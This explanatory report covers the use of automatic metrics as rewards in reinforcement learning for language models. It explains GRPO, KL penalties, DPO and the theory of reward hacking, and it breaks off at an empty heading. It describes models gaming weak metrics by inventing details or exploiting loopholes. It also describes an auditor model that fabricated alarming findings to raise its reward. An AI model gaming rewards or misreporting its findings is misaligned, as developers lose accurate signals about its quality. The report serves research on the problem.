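# Evaluation metrics as rewards in reinforcement learning for language models, and what happens when the metric is weak

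## How an evaluation metric becomes a training reward

Reinforcement learning trains a system by scoring its outputs and adjusting the system so that higher-scoring outputs become more likely. The score is called the *reward*. Since the mid-2010s, researchers have applied this method to language models, which write text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Written text has no obvious source of reward. Human readers can score it, but this is slow and somewhat expensive. A faster and cheaper alternative is an *evaluation metric*, an automatic procedure that gives a text a score meant to track some quality, such as accuracy or fluency.

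Metrics were first used to compare finished systems. When a metric becomes the reward, training increases whatever the metric detects, which can differ from what its designers wanted to measure. This difference matters a great deal for *factual consistency*, which means that a source document supports everything a text says. Automatic scores for factual consistency fail to detect many errors, and some changes to a text raise the score without making the text more accurate.

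### From next-word prediction to whole-text scores

Developers usually train a language model on human-written text. At each position, the model receives the preceding words from the text, and training raises the probability it assigns to the word that actually comes next. *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues, 2015) pointed out two mismatches between this procedure and how people use the trained model.

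One problem with training a model to predict the next word of human text is that it never sees its own mistakes during training. When it writes, each word it picks becomes part of the input for the next, so an odd choice gives it input unlike anything it trained on, and errors accumulate. Ranzato and colleagues named this *exposure bias*. An earlier remedy fed the model some of its own words during training but kept the human text as the target, which produces wrong targets once the two texts are misaligned. If the human sentence is "I took a long walk" and the model has written "I took a walk", the target for the next position is "walk" again.

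The other mismatch is that training scored single words, while researchers judged whole outputs with metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE. BLEU measures how many short word sequences in a translation also occur in a human reference translation, and ROUGE measures how much of a reference summary's wording the output recovers. Both are *reference-based* metrics, meaning they compare the output with a human-written text. A *reference-free* metric needs only the input and the output. Training on BLEU directly is difficult because neural networks learn by following a gradient, the slope of the score with respect to the model's parameters, and BLEU has no useful gradient. It is computed from finished words, so a tiny change in the parameters usually leaves every word and the score unchanged. Occasionally the change swaps one word for another, and the score jumps.

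Reinforcement learning can train a model on a metric that has no usable gradient, because it needs only the value of the score. Ranzato and colleagues used REINFORCE, an algorithm that Williams had published in 1992, with BLEU or ROUGE as the reward. Plain REINFORCE failed to converge in reasonable time, because a model that starts by choosing at random from some 10,000 words at every step almost never writes anything worth rewarding. So they first trained the model in the ordinary way, to predict the next word. They then applied reinforcement learning to the last two or three words of each sentence, and extended it a few words at a time until it covered the whole sentence. Reinforcement learning is still usually used to refine a model that already writes well.

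On a headline-writing task, their method raised the ROUGE score from 13.0 to 16.2. But the model trained on ROUGE scored 5.8 on BLEU, a closely related metric, while the model with ordinary training alone scored 8.2.

Researchers soon extended the approach to other tasks, including video captioning. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, explains that the first rewards measured word overlap and led models to produce disfluent text that scored well, and that metrics of semantic similarity later replaced them and reduced the problem. By 2022 the practice was routine enough that Ramamurthy, Sifa and colleagues (2022), in *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing?*, released a software library with 15 ready-to-use metrics and rewards, including SummaC, which measures the factual consistency of summaries.

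### The training loop

Write $x$ for the input (say, a news article), $y$ for an output (a summary of it), and $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ for the probability that the model with parameters $\theta$ produces $y$ when given $x$. In the vocabulary of reinforcement learning the model is the *policy*. If $r(x,y)$ is the reward, training looks for parameters that make the expected reward large:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\, r(x,y) \,\big]$$

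Each round of training has the same steps. The current policy writes one or more outputs. The metric scores them. The training program compares each score with a baseline $b$, usually some kind of average, and then shifts the parameters so that outputs above the baseline become more probable and outputs below it less so. The REINFORCE gradient gives the direction of the shift:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\, (r(x,y) - b)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,\big]$$

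The expected reward is the sum of $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(x,y)$ over all possible outputs $y$, and only the probability depends on $\theta$. Since $\nabla \pi = \pi \nabla \log \pi$, the gradient of this sum is also an average over outputs drawn from the policy, so it can be estimated from a few samples. Subtracting $b$ from the reward makes the estimate less noisy without changing its average, because the probabilities always sum to one and the extra term is therefore zero. The gradient does not involve the derivative of $r$, so any procedure that returns a number can serve as the reward.

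Methods differ mainly in how they obtain the baseline. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), long the standard algorithm, trains a second network, typically about as large as the policy, to predict it. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, replaced that network with a simple comparison. Its algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), samples a group of $G$ outputs for the same input and gives each an *advantage* relative to the group:

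$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

The advantage replaces $r - b$ in the gradient. GRPO also uses PPO's clipping rule, which limits the gain from changing any token's probability on a single batch of samples. Some later versions, including the one in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), leave out the division by the standard deviation. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that this division gives extra weight to inputs whose outputs score almost alike. DeepSeek still used GRPO to train the specialist models behind its 2026 DeepSeek-V4 series.

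A single score covers the whole output, so every token in output $i$ receives the same $\hat{A}_i$. *A Brief Overview* (2026) notes, in a review of related training methods, that this makes it very hard to assign credit or blame to particular tokens.

In *Advancing Speech Understanding in Speech-Aware Language Models with GRPO*, Elmakies, Aronowitz and colleagues at IBM Research (2025) trained a model with about two billion parameters to answer questions about audiobook recordings. The model wrote eight answers to each question, and the reward for each answer was its BLEU score against a reference answer. BLEU on new questions rose from 27.7 to 44.9, compared with 40.9 for ordinary training on the reference answers. They then repeated the run with four other overlap metrics as the reward. Each of the five metrics was highest in the run that used it as the reward, and the four runs rewarded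 with other metrics reached a BLEU of only about 38 to 39. All five runs still beat the untrained model on every metric, so the metrics do have something in common. The evaluation used only automatic metrics, so it is unknown whether people would have preferred the answers.

### Four summaries and an invented date

Suppose an article reports that a city closed a bridge after an inspection, and gives no date. The policy writes four summaries, and a factual consistency metric scores them 0.9, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4. The mean is 0.6. In the version of GRPO without the division, the advantages are +0.3, 0, −0.1 and −0.2. (Dividing by the standard deviation, about 0.19, would stretch them to roughly +1.6, 0, −0.5 and −1.1 without changing any sign.)

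Suppose that summary A, the top one, gives a made-up date, 12 March, for the closure, and the metric didn't detect the error. A careful reader might have given that summary 0.3. The two right-hand columns show what would have followed from that score.

| Summary | Metric's score | Advantage | Careful reader's score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (invented date) | 0.9 | +0.3 | 0.3 | −0.15 |
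| B | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | +0.15 |
| C | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.5 | +0.05 |
| D | 0.4 | −0.2 | 0.4 | −0.05 |

With the metric's scores, training raises the probability of every token in A, including those of "12 March". Because the same parameters produce all the model's summaries, the model also becomes slightly more likely to supply a date when summarising other articles that have none. The metric's mistake also raises the mean score, which distorts the signal for the other three summaries. Training makes C less likely when it should have made it slightly more likely.

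A single scoring error has little effect on training. Over thousands of articles, errors that fall at random on good and bad summaries largely cancel out. But if summaries with invented details tend to score above their group's average, training keeps making such details more likely. This would happen if the metric favoured specific-sounding sentences and did not check dates.

### The KL penalty

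Most implementations add a term that holds the policy near its starting point. With $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for the model as it was before reinforcement learning, the penalised reward is

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

The penalty lowers the reward for an output that has become much more probable than it was at the start, and $\beta$ sets how strongly. The average of the logarithm over the policy's own outputs is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, so the term is called the *KL penalty*. PPO implementations usually include it in the reward, as here, while the original GRPO adds it to the training objective separately.

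Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the reasons for it. A learned reward is accurate only for the kind of text it has seen, so the policy should not stray far from such text, and without a restraint the policy may also collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. They also restate a known result, that the policy which maximises the penalised reward has an exact form:

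$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big( r(x,y)/\beta \big)$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Applied to the bridge example, the formula shows what the penalty can and cannot do. Let the four summaries be the only possible outputs, each with probability 25% at the start. With $\beta = 1$ the best policy produces summary A, invented date and all, 33% of the time. With $\beta = 0.1$ the figure is 93%. A stronger penalty slows the drift towards A but never reverses it, because the penalty restrains all departures from the starting model alike and carries no information about dates.

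Papers differ in how strongly they apply the penalty, if they use it at all. DeepSeekMath used a $\beta$ of 0.04. Elmakies and colleagues chose 0.02 after finding that training diverged at zero and that larger values limited the reward. Ramamurthy's group found that a policy without the penalty easily reached a high reward but produced less natural text. *DeepSeek-V3.2*, however, reports that a weak penalty, or none, can work better in mathematics, and *Aryabhata 2* (2026), which describes a model for science and mathematics problems, dropped the penalty because a second copy of the model would not fit in memory. A program can check the answers in those tasks, but when the reward is a fallible metric, Rafailov and colleagues' first reason for keeping the penalty applies more strongly.

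### Learning from preference pairs

Scores can also enter training as comparisons. A *preference pair* consists of two outputs, $y_1$ and $y_2$, for one input $x$, and a label marking the better one. The older way to use such pairs is to fit a reward model $r$ to them, then use $r$ as the reward in the loop above. The fit usually assumes the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability of preferring $y_1$ to $y_2$ is $\sigma(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability.

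Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method of Rafailov and colleagues, removes the intermediate step. The formula for the best policy can be turned round to express the reward through the policy: $r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$. The term with $Z(x)$ is hard to compute, but it is the same for both outputs in a pair, and Bradley–Terry uses only the difference between rewards, so it cancels. What remains is a loss that involves nothing but the policy and its starting point. Let $d_\theta(y)$ be the logarithm of the ratio between the probability that the policy now gives $y$ and the probability that the starting model gave it. With $y_w$ for the preferred output and $y_l$ for the other, the loss is

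$$L(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}\Big[ \log \sigma\Big( \beta\, \big( d_\theta(y_w) - d_\theta(y_l) \big) \Big) \Big]$$

Lowering this loss raises the probability of $y_w$ relative to $y_l$, most strongly for pairs that the policy currently ranks in the wrong order. DPO is not strictly reinforcement learning, since the model need not generate anything during training, but it has the same objective as reward maximisation with a KL penalty.

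The labels in DPO's original setting came from people, but a metric can produce them by scoring both outputs and preferring the higher. *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics* (Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson, 2026) does this with two metrics and discards every pair on which they disagree. Converting scores to labels removes the size of the gap, so 0.9 against 0.4 counts the same as 0.6 against 0.5. This is convenient when metrics use different scales, but it does not help in the bridge example, where A still beats D and the preferred summary contains the invented date. If the two summaries in a pair are identical up to the date, the shared opening cancels out of the loss, and the training signal comes only from the date and the text after it. Ye and colleagues choose near-identical pairs for this reason, so that training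 concentrates on the factual difference. If the label is wrong, training concentrates on reinforcing the error.

### Metrics, reward models and exact checks

An evaluation metric measures a particular quality of a model's output, and many current metrics contain neural networks. An *entailment model*, also called a natural language inference (NLI) model, is a classifier that predicts whether one text follows from another. An *LLM judge* is a language model prompted to score or compare outputs. Developers often combine several metrics in one reward. *Reinforced Curriculum Pre-Alignment for Domain-Adaptive VLMs* (2026), which trains models to answer questions about images, combines the similarity between the answer and the reference, an entailment model's output for the pair, and the overlap between the names in each. An answer earns the reward if the weighted total exceeds a threshold, which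 rises during training.

Developers train a *reward model* to predict quality or human preference, then use its predictions as rewards. Like a metric, it takes in a text and returns a number, and Gehrmann argues that the two are similar enough that their research fields are repeating each other's mistakes. The main difference Gehrmann sees is breadth. A metric has a narrow target and a definition that other organisations can reuse, whereas a reward model has to cover everything a developer wants from an assistant, including when to refuse a request. Developers also commonly use metrics to label the training data for reward models, so a metric's blind spots can pass to the reward model.

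An exact check compares the output with a known answer. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) defines the reward as 1 if the output is equivalent to the correct answer and 0 otherwise. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) as training on tasks with verifiable outcomes, such as mathematics problems. (Elmakies and colleagues apply the same label to BLEU, which checks wording and not correctness.) Exact checks are attractive because they leave less room for *reward hacking*, which means raising the reward in ways that do not serve the goal it stands for. DeepSeek gave this reason for training its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Zero with rules for accuracy and format. Its developers found that a neural reward model "may suffer from reward hacking" in large-scale training,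 according to a passage quoted in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026). But some tasks have no single correct answer to compare with, such as summarizing an article. For its general tasks, even *DeepSeek-V3.2* relies on a reward model that grades each answer against a list of criteria.

### Factual consistency, factuality and underdeveloped metrics

A text is factually consistent if its source supports it, and factual if it is true of the world, which a judge has to assess against outside evidence. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of an article saying that the US Food and Drug Administration approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019. A summary saying that the agency rejected the vaccine is both inconsistent with the article and false. A summary can also have one property without the other. If the article never names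 the manufacturer, a summary that adds "made by Merck" is true but inconsistent, because the article does not support it. A summary that faithfully repeats an article's mistake is consistent but false.

Authors use "faithfulness" and "factuality" differently. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) separates the two roughly as this report does, while Ye and colleagues often write "factuality" to mean consistency with the source. *HalluLens* (2025), a benchmark paper, bases the distinction on what a judge checks the text against, which is what matters in practice for rewards. A consistency metric needs only the document and the summary, which the training program already has. A factuality metric needs evidence from another source, such as a search engine, and can fail because that evidence is missing or wrong.

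Ye and colleagues write that, for consistency in summaries, "existing metrics remain underdeveloped, limiting their effectiveness as signals for shaping model behaviour". They say that even the best metrics handle subtle inconsistencies poorly and may penalise accurate text. A metric is *underdeveloped* in this sense if it often disagrees with careful human judgement on single outputs, misses whole kinds of error, or responds to features unrelated to its target. Reward models also have this last fault. Gehrmann cites studies in which they favoured longer or more confident-sounding answers.

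Researchers can test whether a metric ranks whole systems in the right order or whether it ranks individual outputs correctly. Gehrmann points out that success at one does not guarantee success at the other. Over thousands of summaries, a metric's errors may cancel well enough to show which of two systems is better. But training relies on the differences between a few outputs for the same input, and in a group of four, errors have little chance to cancel.

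## Theory of optimising an imperfect metric

In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical measure tends to lose its value once officials use it for control. Marilyn Strathern gave *Goodhart's law* its usual wording in 1997: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) mentions universities that rejected their best-qualified applicants to look more selective, and a program that played a boat-racing game by circling to collect bonus items instead of following the track.

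When reinforcement learning optimises a weak metric, simple mathematics shows how much quality is lost in particular cases and which conditions make the loss severe. Goodhart's law does not quantify this loss.

### The best policy under a KL penalty

The formula given earlier for the policy that maximises the penalised reward has a short derivation. For a fixed input, the formula is $\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$. Using it to rewrite the objective for any policy $\pi$ gives

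$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r(y)] - \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} \;=\; \beta \log Z - \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi^*(y)}$$

The first term on the right does not depend on the policy. The sum after it is the KL divergence between $\pi$ and $\pi^*$, which is never negative and equals zero only when the two are the same. So $\pi^*$ is the only optimal policy.

The parameter $\lambda = 1/\beta$ measures the strength of optimisation. At $\lambda = 0$ the best policy is the starting model. For larger $\lambda$, the best policy multiplies the starting model's odds of one output against another by $e^{\lambda d}$, where $d$ is the first output's score minus the second's. True quality is not in the formula, so it can affect the result only through the score.

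### How unintended traits spread

Let $z(y)$ be any trait that can be expressed as a number, such as the length of a summary, or 1 if it leaves out the article's details and 0 if it keeps them. Write $\mathbb{E}_\lambda$ for an average over the best policy's outputs at strength $\lambda$. Differentiating the formula for that policy gives

$$\frac{d\pi_\lambda(y)}{d\lambda} = \pi_\lambda(y)\,\big( r(y) - \mathbb{E}_\lambda[r] \big)$$

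Outputs that score above the current average become more probable, and the rest less so. Multiplying both sides by $z(y)$ and summing over all outputs gives the rate at which the trait's average changes:

$$\frac{d}{d\lambda}\, \mathbb{E}_\lambda[z] = \mathrm{Cov}_\lambda(z, r)$$

The right-hand side is the covariance between the trait and the reward, which is positive when outputs with more of the trait tend to score higher. The equation holds for every trait, including those the metric was not designed to reward. In the bridge example, the trait "contains the invented date" has a covariance of 0.075 with the metric's score at the start. At $\lambda = 1$, the share of outputs containing the date should therefore rise by about 7.5 percentage points, from 25% to 32.5%, which is close to the exact figure of 33%.

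For a trait that is either present or absent, with share $p$, the covariance equals $p(1-p)\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is the gap between the average scores of outputs with the trait and outputs without it. Suppose that 5% of a model's summaries leave out the details of an article, and that these summaries score 0.1 higher on average because they contain fewer claims for the metric to reject. If the gap stays constant, the share of such summaries under the best policy rises as optimisation gets stronger, from 13% at $\beta = 0.1$ to 28% at $\beta = 0.05$ and 89% at $\beta = 0.02$.

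The Price equation, published in 1970, is a similar equation from evolutionary biology. It describes how a trait's average changes from one generation to the next. *Is information a selectable trait?* (2014) explains that it has one term for the covariance between the trait and fitness, and another for changes in the trait during inheritance, such as mutations. The equation above has only the first term, because optimisation changes how often each output appears but not the outputs themselves.

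The analogy has limits. *The Replicator-Optimization Mechanism* (2026) describes the Price equation as accounting rather than a law of motion. It also notes that only some policy-gradient methods follow the *replicator equation*, in which growth is proportional to advantage over the average. Real training also stops before it reaches the best policy, and behaviour learned on one article carries over to others.

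Researchers have begun to study how traits spread in actual training runs. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Apollo Research with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a formal framework for measuring the training pressures that make a model's traits more or less common. The researchers tested it on several reinforcement learning pipelines. They hope developers can use such measurements to find which pressures make misaligned traits more common, and then remove the cause.

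The covariance in the equation is across outputs for the same input. A metric may correlate with quality across a test set only because some articles are easier to summarise than others, and that correlation does not help training.

### Accurate metrics that barely separate the outputs

The reward is itself a trait of an output. Putting $z = r$ into the equation gives

$$\frac{d}{d\lambda}\, \mathbb{E}_\lambda[r] = \mathrm{Var}_\lambda(r)$$

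so the reward rises slowly if the policy's outputs all score nearly alike. For true quality $q$, the rate is the correlation between $q$ and $r$ multiplied by both standard deviations. Compare a metric that correlates perfectly with quality but whose scores have a standard deviation of only 0.01, with one that correlates at 0.5 and has a standard deviation of 0.2. At the same $\beta$, quality initially rises ten times as fast under the less accurate metric.

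Razin and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, proved that gradient-based training takes very long to improve a policy if the rewards vary little over the outputs that the policy is likely to produce, because the objective is nearly flat there. This holds however accurate the reward model is, where accuracy means the share of output pairs that it ranks in the same order as the true reward. A perfectly accurate reward model can therefore improve the policy less than a less accurate one in the same amount of training. How much the rewards vary also depends on the policy, so a reward model that works well for training one language model may work poorly for another. Their experiments, with models of up to 8 billion parameters, agreed with the theory.

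Rescaling the scores partly solves this problem. Multiplying every score by 20 has the same effect as dividing $\beta$ by 20, and the version of GRPO that divides by the group's standard deviation rescales the scores automatically. But rescaling also enlarges any noise in the scores, and it does nothing when the scores are identical. Suppose a consistency metric gives each summary only a pass or a fail, and 95% of a strong model's summaries pass. If failures are independent, about 81% of groups of four contain no failure, and those groups affect training only through the penalty.

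### Choosing the best of sixteen outputs

The simplest way to optimise a metric is to draw several outputs and keep the one with the highest score. Suppose that a policy's metric scores and the true quality of its outputs are jointly normally distributed, with a correlation of 0.5. Measure each in standard deviations from its own average. Then

$$q = 0.5\, r + e$$

where $e$ is the part of quality that the metric does not detect, and is independent of $r$.

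The highest of 16 draws from a normal distribution is on average about 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so that is the average gain on the metric. Choosing by $r$ has no effect on $e$, whose average stays at zero, so the average gain in quality is half of 1.77, or about 0.88 standard deviations. Choosing by quality directly would give the full 1.77. About one time in six, the output chosen by $r$ is still worse than the policy's average output.

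With 1,000 draws, the metric rises by 3.24 standard deviations and quality by 1.62. In this example, stronger selection always improves quality, but the metric always overstates the improvement by a factor of two. Selection also shifts other traits in proportion to their correlation with the score. If leaving out detail has a correlation of 0.4 with the score, the best of 16 outputs leaves out 0.71 standard deviations more detail than an average output.

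Optimisation with a KL penalty gives the same result. For normal distributions, the covariance does not change as $\lambda$ grows, so quality keeps rising at half the rate of the metric.

### When the policy can produce the metric's errors

Choosing the highest-scoring of 16 existing outputs can exploit only the metric errors that occur among those 16. Training changes what the policy writes, so it can make a very rare error common.

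A small change to the last example shows the difference. Let one output in a million contain a loophole, perhaps a phrase to which the metric responds wrongly. Such outputs score 10 standard deviations above average, but their quality is 3 standard deviations below average. The best-of-16 method meets one about once in 60,000 attempts, so its average results barely change. Under the KL-penalised optimum, the results depend heavily on the strength of optimisation:

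| Strength ($\lambda = 1/\beta$) | Outputs with the loophole | Average metric score | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.01% | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 1.3% | 1.12 | 0.45 |
| 1.5 | 51% | 5.9 | −1.2 |
| 2 | 98.5% | 9.9 | −2.9 |

Quality rises at first because the covariance between the metric and quality is positive over ordinary outputs and the loophole is too rare to matter. Quality falls once the loophole is common enough to make the overall covariance negative. The metric's average rises throughout, so training appears to keep improving to a developer who watches only the metric.

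Selecting the highest-scoring of a million outputs would usually find the loophole too. Training finds it with far fewer samples if some outputs use part of the loophole and earn part of the extra score, because each round makes those outputs more common in the next. Training can't reinforce use of the loophole if no sampled output comes near it.

In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained a language model to investigate other models for hidden bad behaviour. One reward was a rating of how concerning the findings were, and another was a pass-or-fail score on models with a planted behaviour. The auditor learned to raise its scores by manufacturing alarming findings or stating conclusions it had not established. Rewards based on comparing two investigations of the same model worked better, though the researchers also had to include models with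 nothing planted to keep false alarms low.

Researchers had seen the pattern in the table before anyone studied it systematically in language models. Skalse and colleagues cite experiments from 2018 and 2022 in which the true reward first rose with the substitute reward, then suddenly collapsed. In one set of nine tasks with deliberately imperfect rewards, five led to reward hacking.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect in language models. Human judgements would have been too expensive to collect at every stage, so a large "gold" reward model took the place of the human judges. The researchers used its labels to train smaller reward models, and then optimised policies against the smaller ones. The gold score rose and then fell as the policy moved away from its starting point. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence,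 they fitted these curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a' - b' \log d)$$

The constants depend on the reward model, and larger reward models allowed a higher peak. The curves are empirical fits, and the gold reward model has faults of its own, so the curves do not show where human judgements would have peaked. Much of the later research was about when the fall occurs and whether a KL penalty can prevent it.

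### When a proxy cannot be hacked

Researchers in this area call the reward used in training a *proxy* for the true reward. Skalse and colleagues gave the first formal definition of a proxy that is safe to optimise. Write $J(\pi)$ for the expected true reward of a policy and $\tilde{J}(\pi)$ for its expected proxy reward. The pair is *hackable* if some two policies satisfy

$$\tilde{J}(\pi) < \tilde{J}(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J(\pi) > J(\pi')$$

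so that moving from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. If no such two policies exist, the pair is *unhackable*.

They proved that this condition is extremely hard to meet. Over all policies that choose their actions with some randomness, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks the policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards treats all policies as equal. The proof assumes a finite environment and a reward that depends only on the current state and action, but makes no assumption about how the environment responds to actions.

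Even if a metric ranks every output correctly, optimising it can lower quality. Suppose a model can write three summaries with true qualities of 0, 0.6 and 1, which the metric scores as 0, 0.4 and 1. A policy that always writes the middle summary has a quality of 0.6 and a score of 0.4. Another policy writes the best and the worst summary half the time each, so its average quality and average score are both 0.5. Replacing the first policy with the second raises the score and lowers the quality. This happens because expected values depend on the distances between outputs, which the metric gets wrong despite ranking them correctly.

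Restricting the set of policies helps in some cases. Skalse and colleagues proved that any finite set of policies that do not all behave identically has an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward. In their example, a robot either cleans or ignores each of three equally important rooms. A proxy that counts only two of the rooms is unhackable, because neglecting the third cannot lose more true reward than cleaning one of the others gains. A proxy that counts only one room is hackable, because it ranks cleaning only that room above cleaning both of the others. The stricter result for random policies applies to language models, because they assign probabilities to their outputs and training adjusts these continuously. Considering only policies that already score well on the proxy does not avoid this result.

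Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is "arguably too strict". It counts pairs of policies that training would never reach, and it treats a trivial loss of quality the same as a disaster. They conclude that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable, and recommend using them to train a policy that developers then validate before release.

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw and colleagues, 2024) sets a weaker requirement, under which a reward counts as a proxy if it correlates with the true reward on the behaviour of some base policy. According to *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), which restates the definition, such a proxy is hackable if the policy that maximises it has a lower true reward than the base policy. This is closer to what a developer wants to know, which is whether training would make the model worse. The metric with the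 loophole is also hackable in this sense. Its correlation with quality is 0.5 on the starting policy's outputs, but optimising against it reduces quality far below the starting level.

### Heavy-tailed errors and the KL penalty

A KL penalty would solve the problem if a policy close to its starting point could never exploit the metric's errors much. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, showed that this depends on how often extreme errors occur. They write the proxy reward as $U = V + X$, where $V$ is the true utility and $X$ is the error. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of values above $x$ eventually falls more slowly than any exponential:

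$$\lim_{x \to \infty} e^{tx} \Pr(X > x) = \infty \quad \text{for all } t > 0$$

A normal distribution is light-tailed, and so is any distribution with an upper limit.

Suppose errors make the proxy reward heavy-tailed on the starting policy's outputs, while true utility is light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues proved that some policies then have an arbitrarily high proxy reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the starting model, but an average utility close to the starting model's or below it. These policies produce ordinary text almost all the time and, very rarely, an output whose reward is enormously inflated by error. For example, if outputs that score above 1,000 have a starting probability of one in a million, raising that to one in a thousand adds about 1 to the average reward, with a KL divergence of less than 0.01. If the reward were normally distributed with a standard deviation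 of 1, the same gain would require a KL divergence of 0.5. In the heavy-tailed case, the formula for the best policy also breaks down because $Z$ is infinite for every $\beta$.

They also proved that if $X$ and $V$ are independent and light-tailed, and $V$ has no upper limit, then the best policy's utility grows without limit as the penalty weakens. The example with normal distributions, in which quality keeps rising, is one such case. Similar results hold for an optimiser that picks randomly among outputs above a score threshold, so the tails also matter without a KL penalty.

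Only some high-reward policies are bad, and Kwa and colleagues think ordinary training would more likely end with a high KL divergence than with a tiny one. They expect more trouble if a developer caps the divergence. With such a cap, once the reward is large, a policy can gain more by making its rare errors more extreme than by keeping its ordinary outputs good.

To see which case applies in practice, they sampled rewards from two open reward models. For one, Starling 7B-alpha, they scored 30,000 random token sequences and 16,000 texts written by a chat model. The rewards for the chat model's texts looked approximately normal. Those for the random sequences were harder to classify, but consistent with light tails. They also searched for sequences with unusually high rewards. The best one they found was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would have produced a KL divergence of about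 13, while raising the average reward by only about 0.02.

Many factual consistency metrics give scores between 0 and 1, so their errors cannot be heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward prevents the catastrophic case. Ordinary losses can still occur, as in the loophole example, where the largest error has a fixed size but the text still ends up very poor. The favourable theorem does not apply either, because a summary's accuracy has an upper limit. The theorem also assumes that a metric's error is independent of quality, which Kwa and colleagues acknowledge is doubtful. If a metric overlooks errors mainly in vague or confused summaries, its mistakes are largest where quality is lowest.

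### What the theory leaves to measurement

Researchers cannot tell from these results which traits a particular metric rewards. The covariance equation applies equally to leaving out detail, copying sentences from the source and checking dates correctly. To find out which of these will spread, researchers have to score a policy's outputs, have people judge the same outputs, and compare summaries of the same article. They have to repeat this during training, because the covariance can change sign as the policy changes. A correlation measured on older systems' summaries may not hold even at the start of training.

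Rare errors are harder to measure. If one output in a million exploits a loophole, a sample of 16,000, the number Kwa and colleagues drew from the chat model, has a 98% chance of containing no such output. The correlation would then look the same as for a metric without the loophole. A deliberate search for high-scoring bad text is more likely to find a loophole, although a failed search does not prove that none exists.

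The theorems also do not establish how far a real training run will optimise the metric. Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable reward is "far from a guarantee of hacking". In the loophole example, the same metric improves the policy at $\lambda = 1$ and ruins it at $\lambda = 1.5$, and a developer could not calculate the safe limit without already knowing about the loophole.

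## Tests of factual consistency metrics

Which details training makes more common depends on how the metric computes its score. Factual consistency metrics use several quite different methods, and a short example is enough to follow most of them by hand. Suppose the article about the closed bridge reads:

> Inspectors found cracks in two steel beams of the Mill Street bridge. The city closed the bridge to all traffic after the inspection. Repairs will cost about $2 million.

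A model summarises it like this:

> The city closed the bridge on 12 March. Inspectors found cracks in two beams.

The article supports everything in the summary except the date.

### Word and embedding overlap

Overlap metrics such as ROUGE can compare a summary with its source instead of with a human-written reference, which may contain unsupported details. The simplest version measures the share of the summary's words that also occur in the article. In this example, the score is 11 of 14, or 79%, because "on", "12" and "March" do not occur in the article. The invented date lowers the score, but accurate rewording can lower it too. "Officials shut the crossing when inspectors spotted damaged beams" is accurate, yet only three of its nine words occur in the article. The nonsensical summary "Inspectors closed the city" scores 100% because all of its words do.

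Embedding metrics such as BERTScore give credit for similar words as well as identical ones, so "shut" matches "closed". A neural network turns each word into a vector that depends on its context. BERTScore then pairs each word of the summary with the most similar word of the source and averages the similarities. But a wrong number or name also tends to have a vector close to the right one. If the article had said 21 March, BERTScore would probably lower the summary's score only slightly for saying 12 March.

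*TRUE* (Honovich, Aharoni et al., 2022) tested two overlap metrics, word overlap and BERTScore, on sentence pairs that share most of their words but often differ in meaning, such as two sentences that swap a record's producer and drummer. Word overlap had an AUC (area under the ROC curve) of 51%, barely above the 50% expected by chance, and BERTScore had 78%. The AUC is the probability that a metric scores a randomly chosen consistent text above a randomly chosen inconsistent one.

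### Question answering

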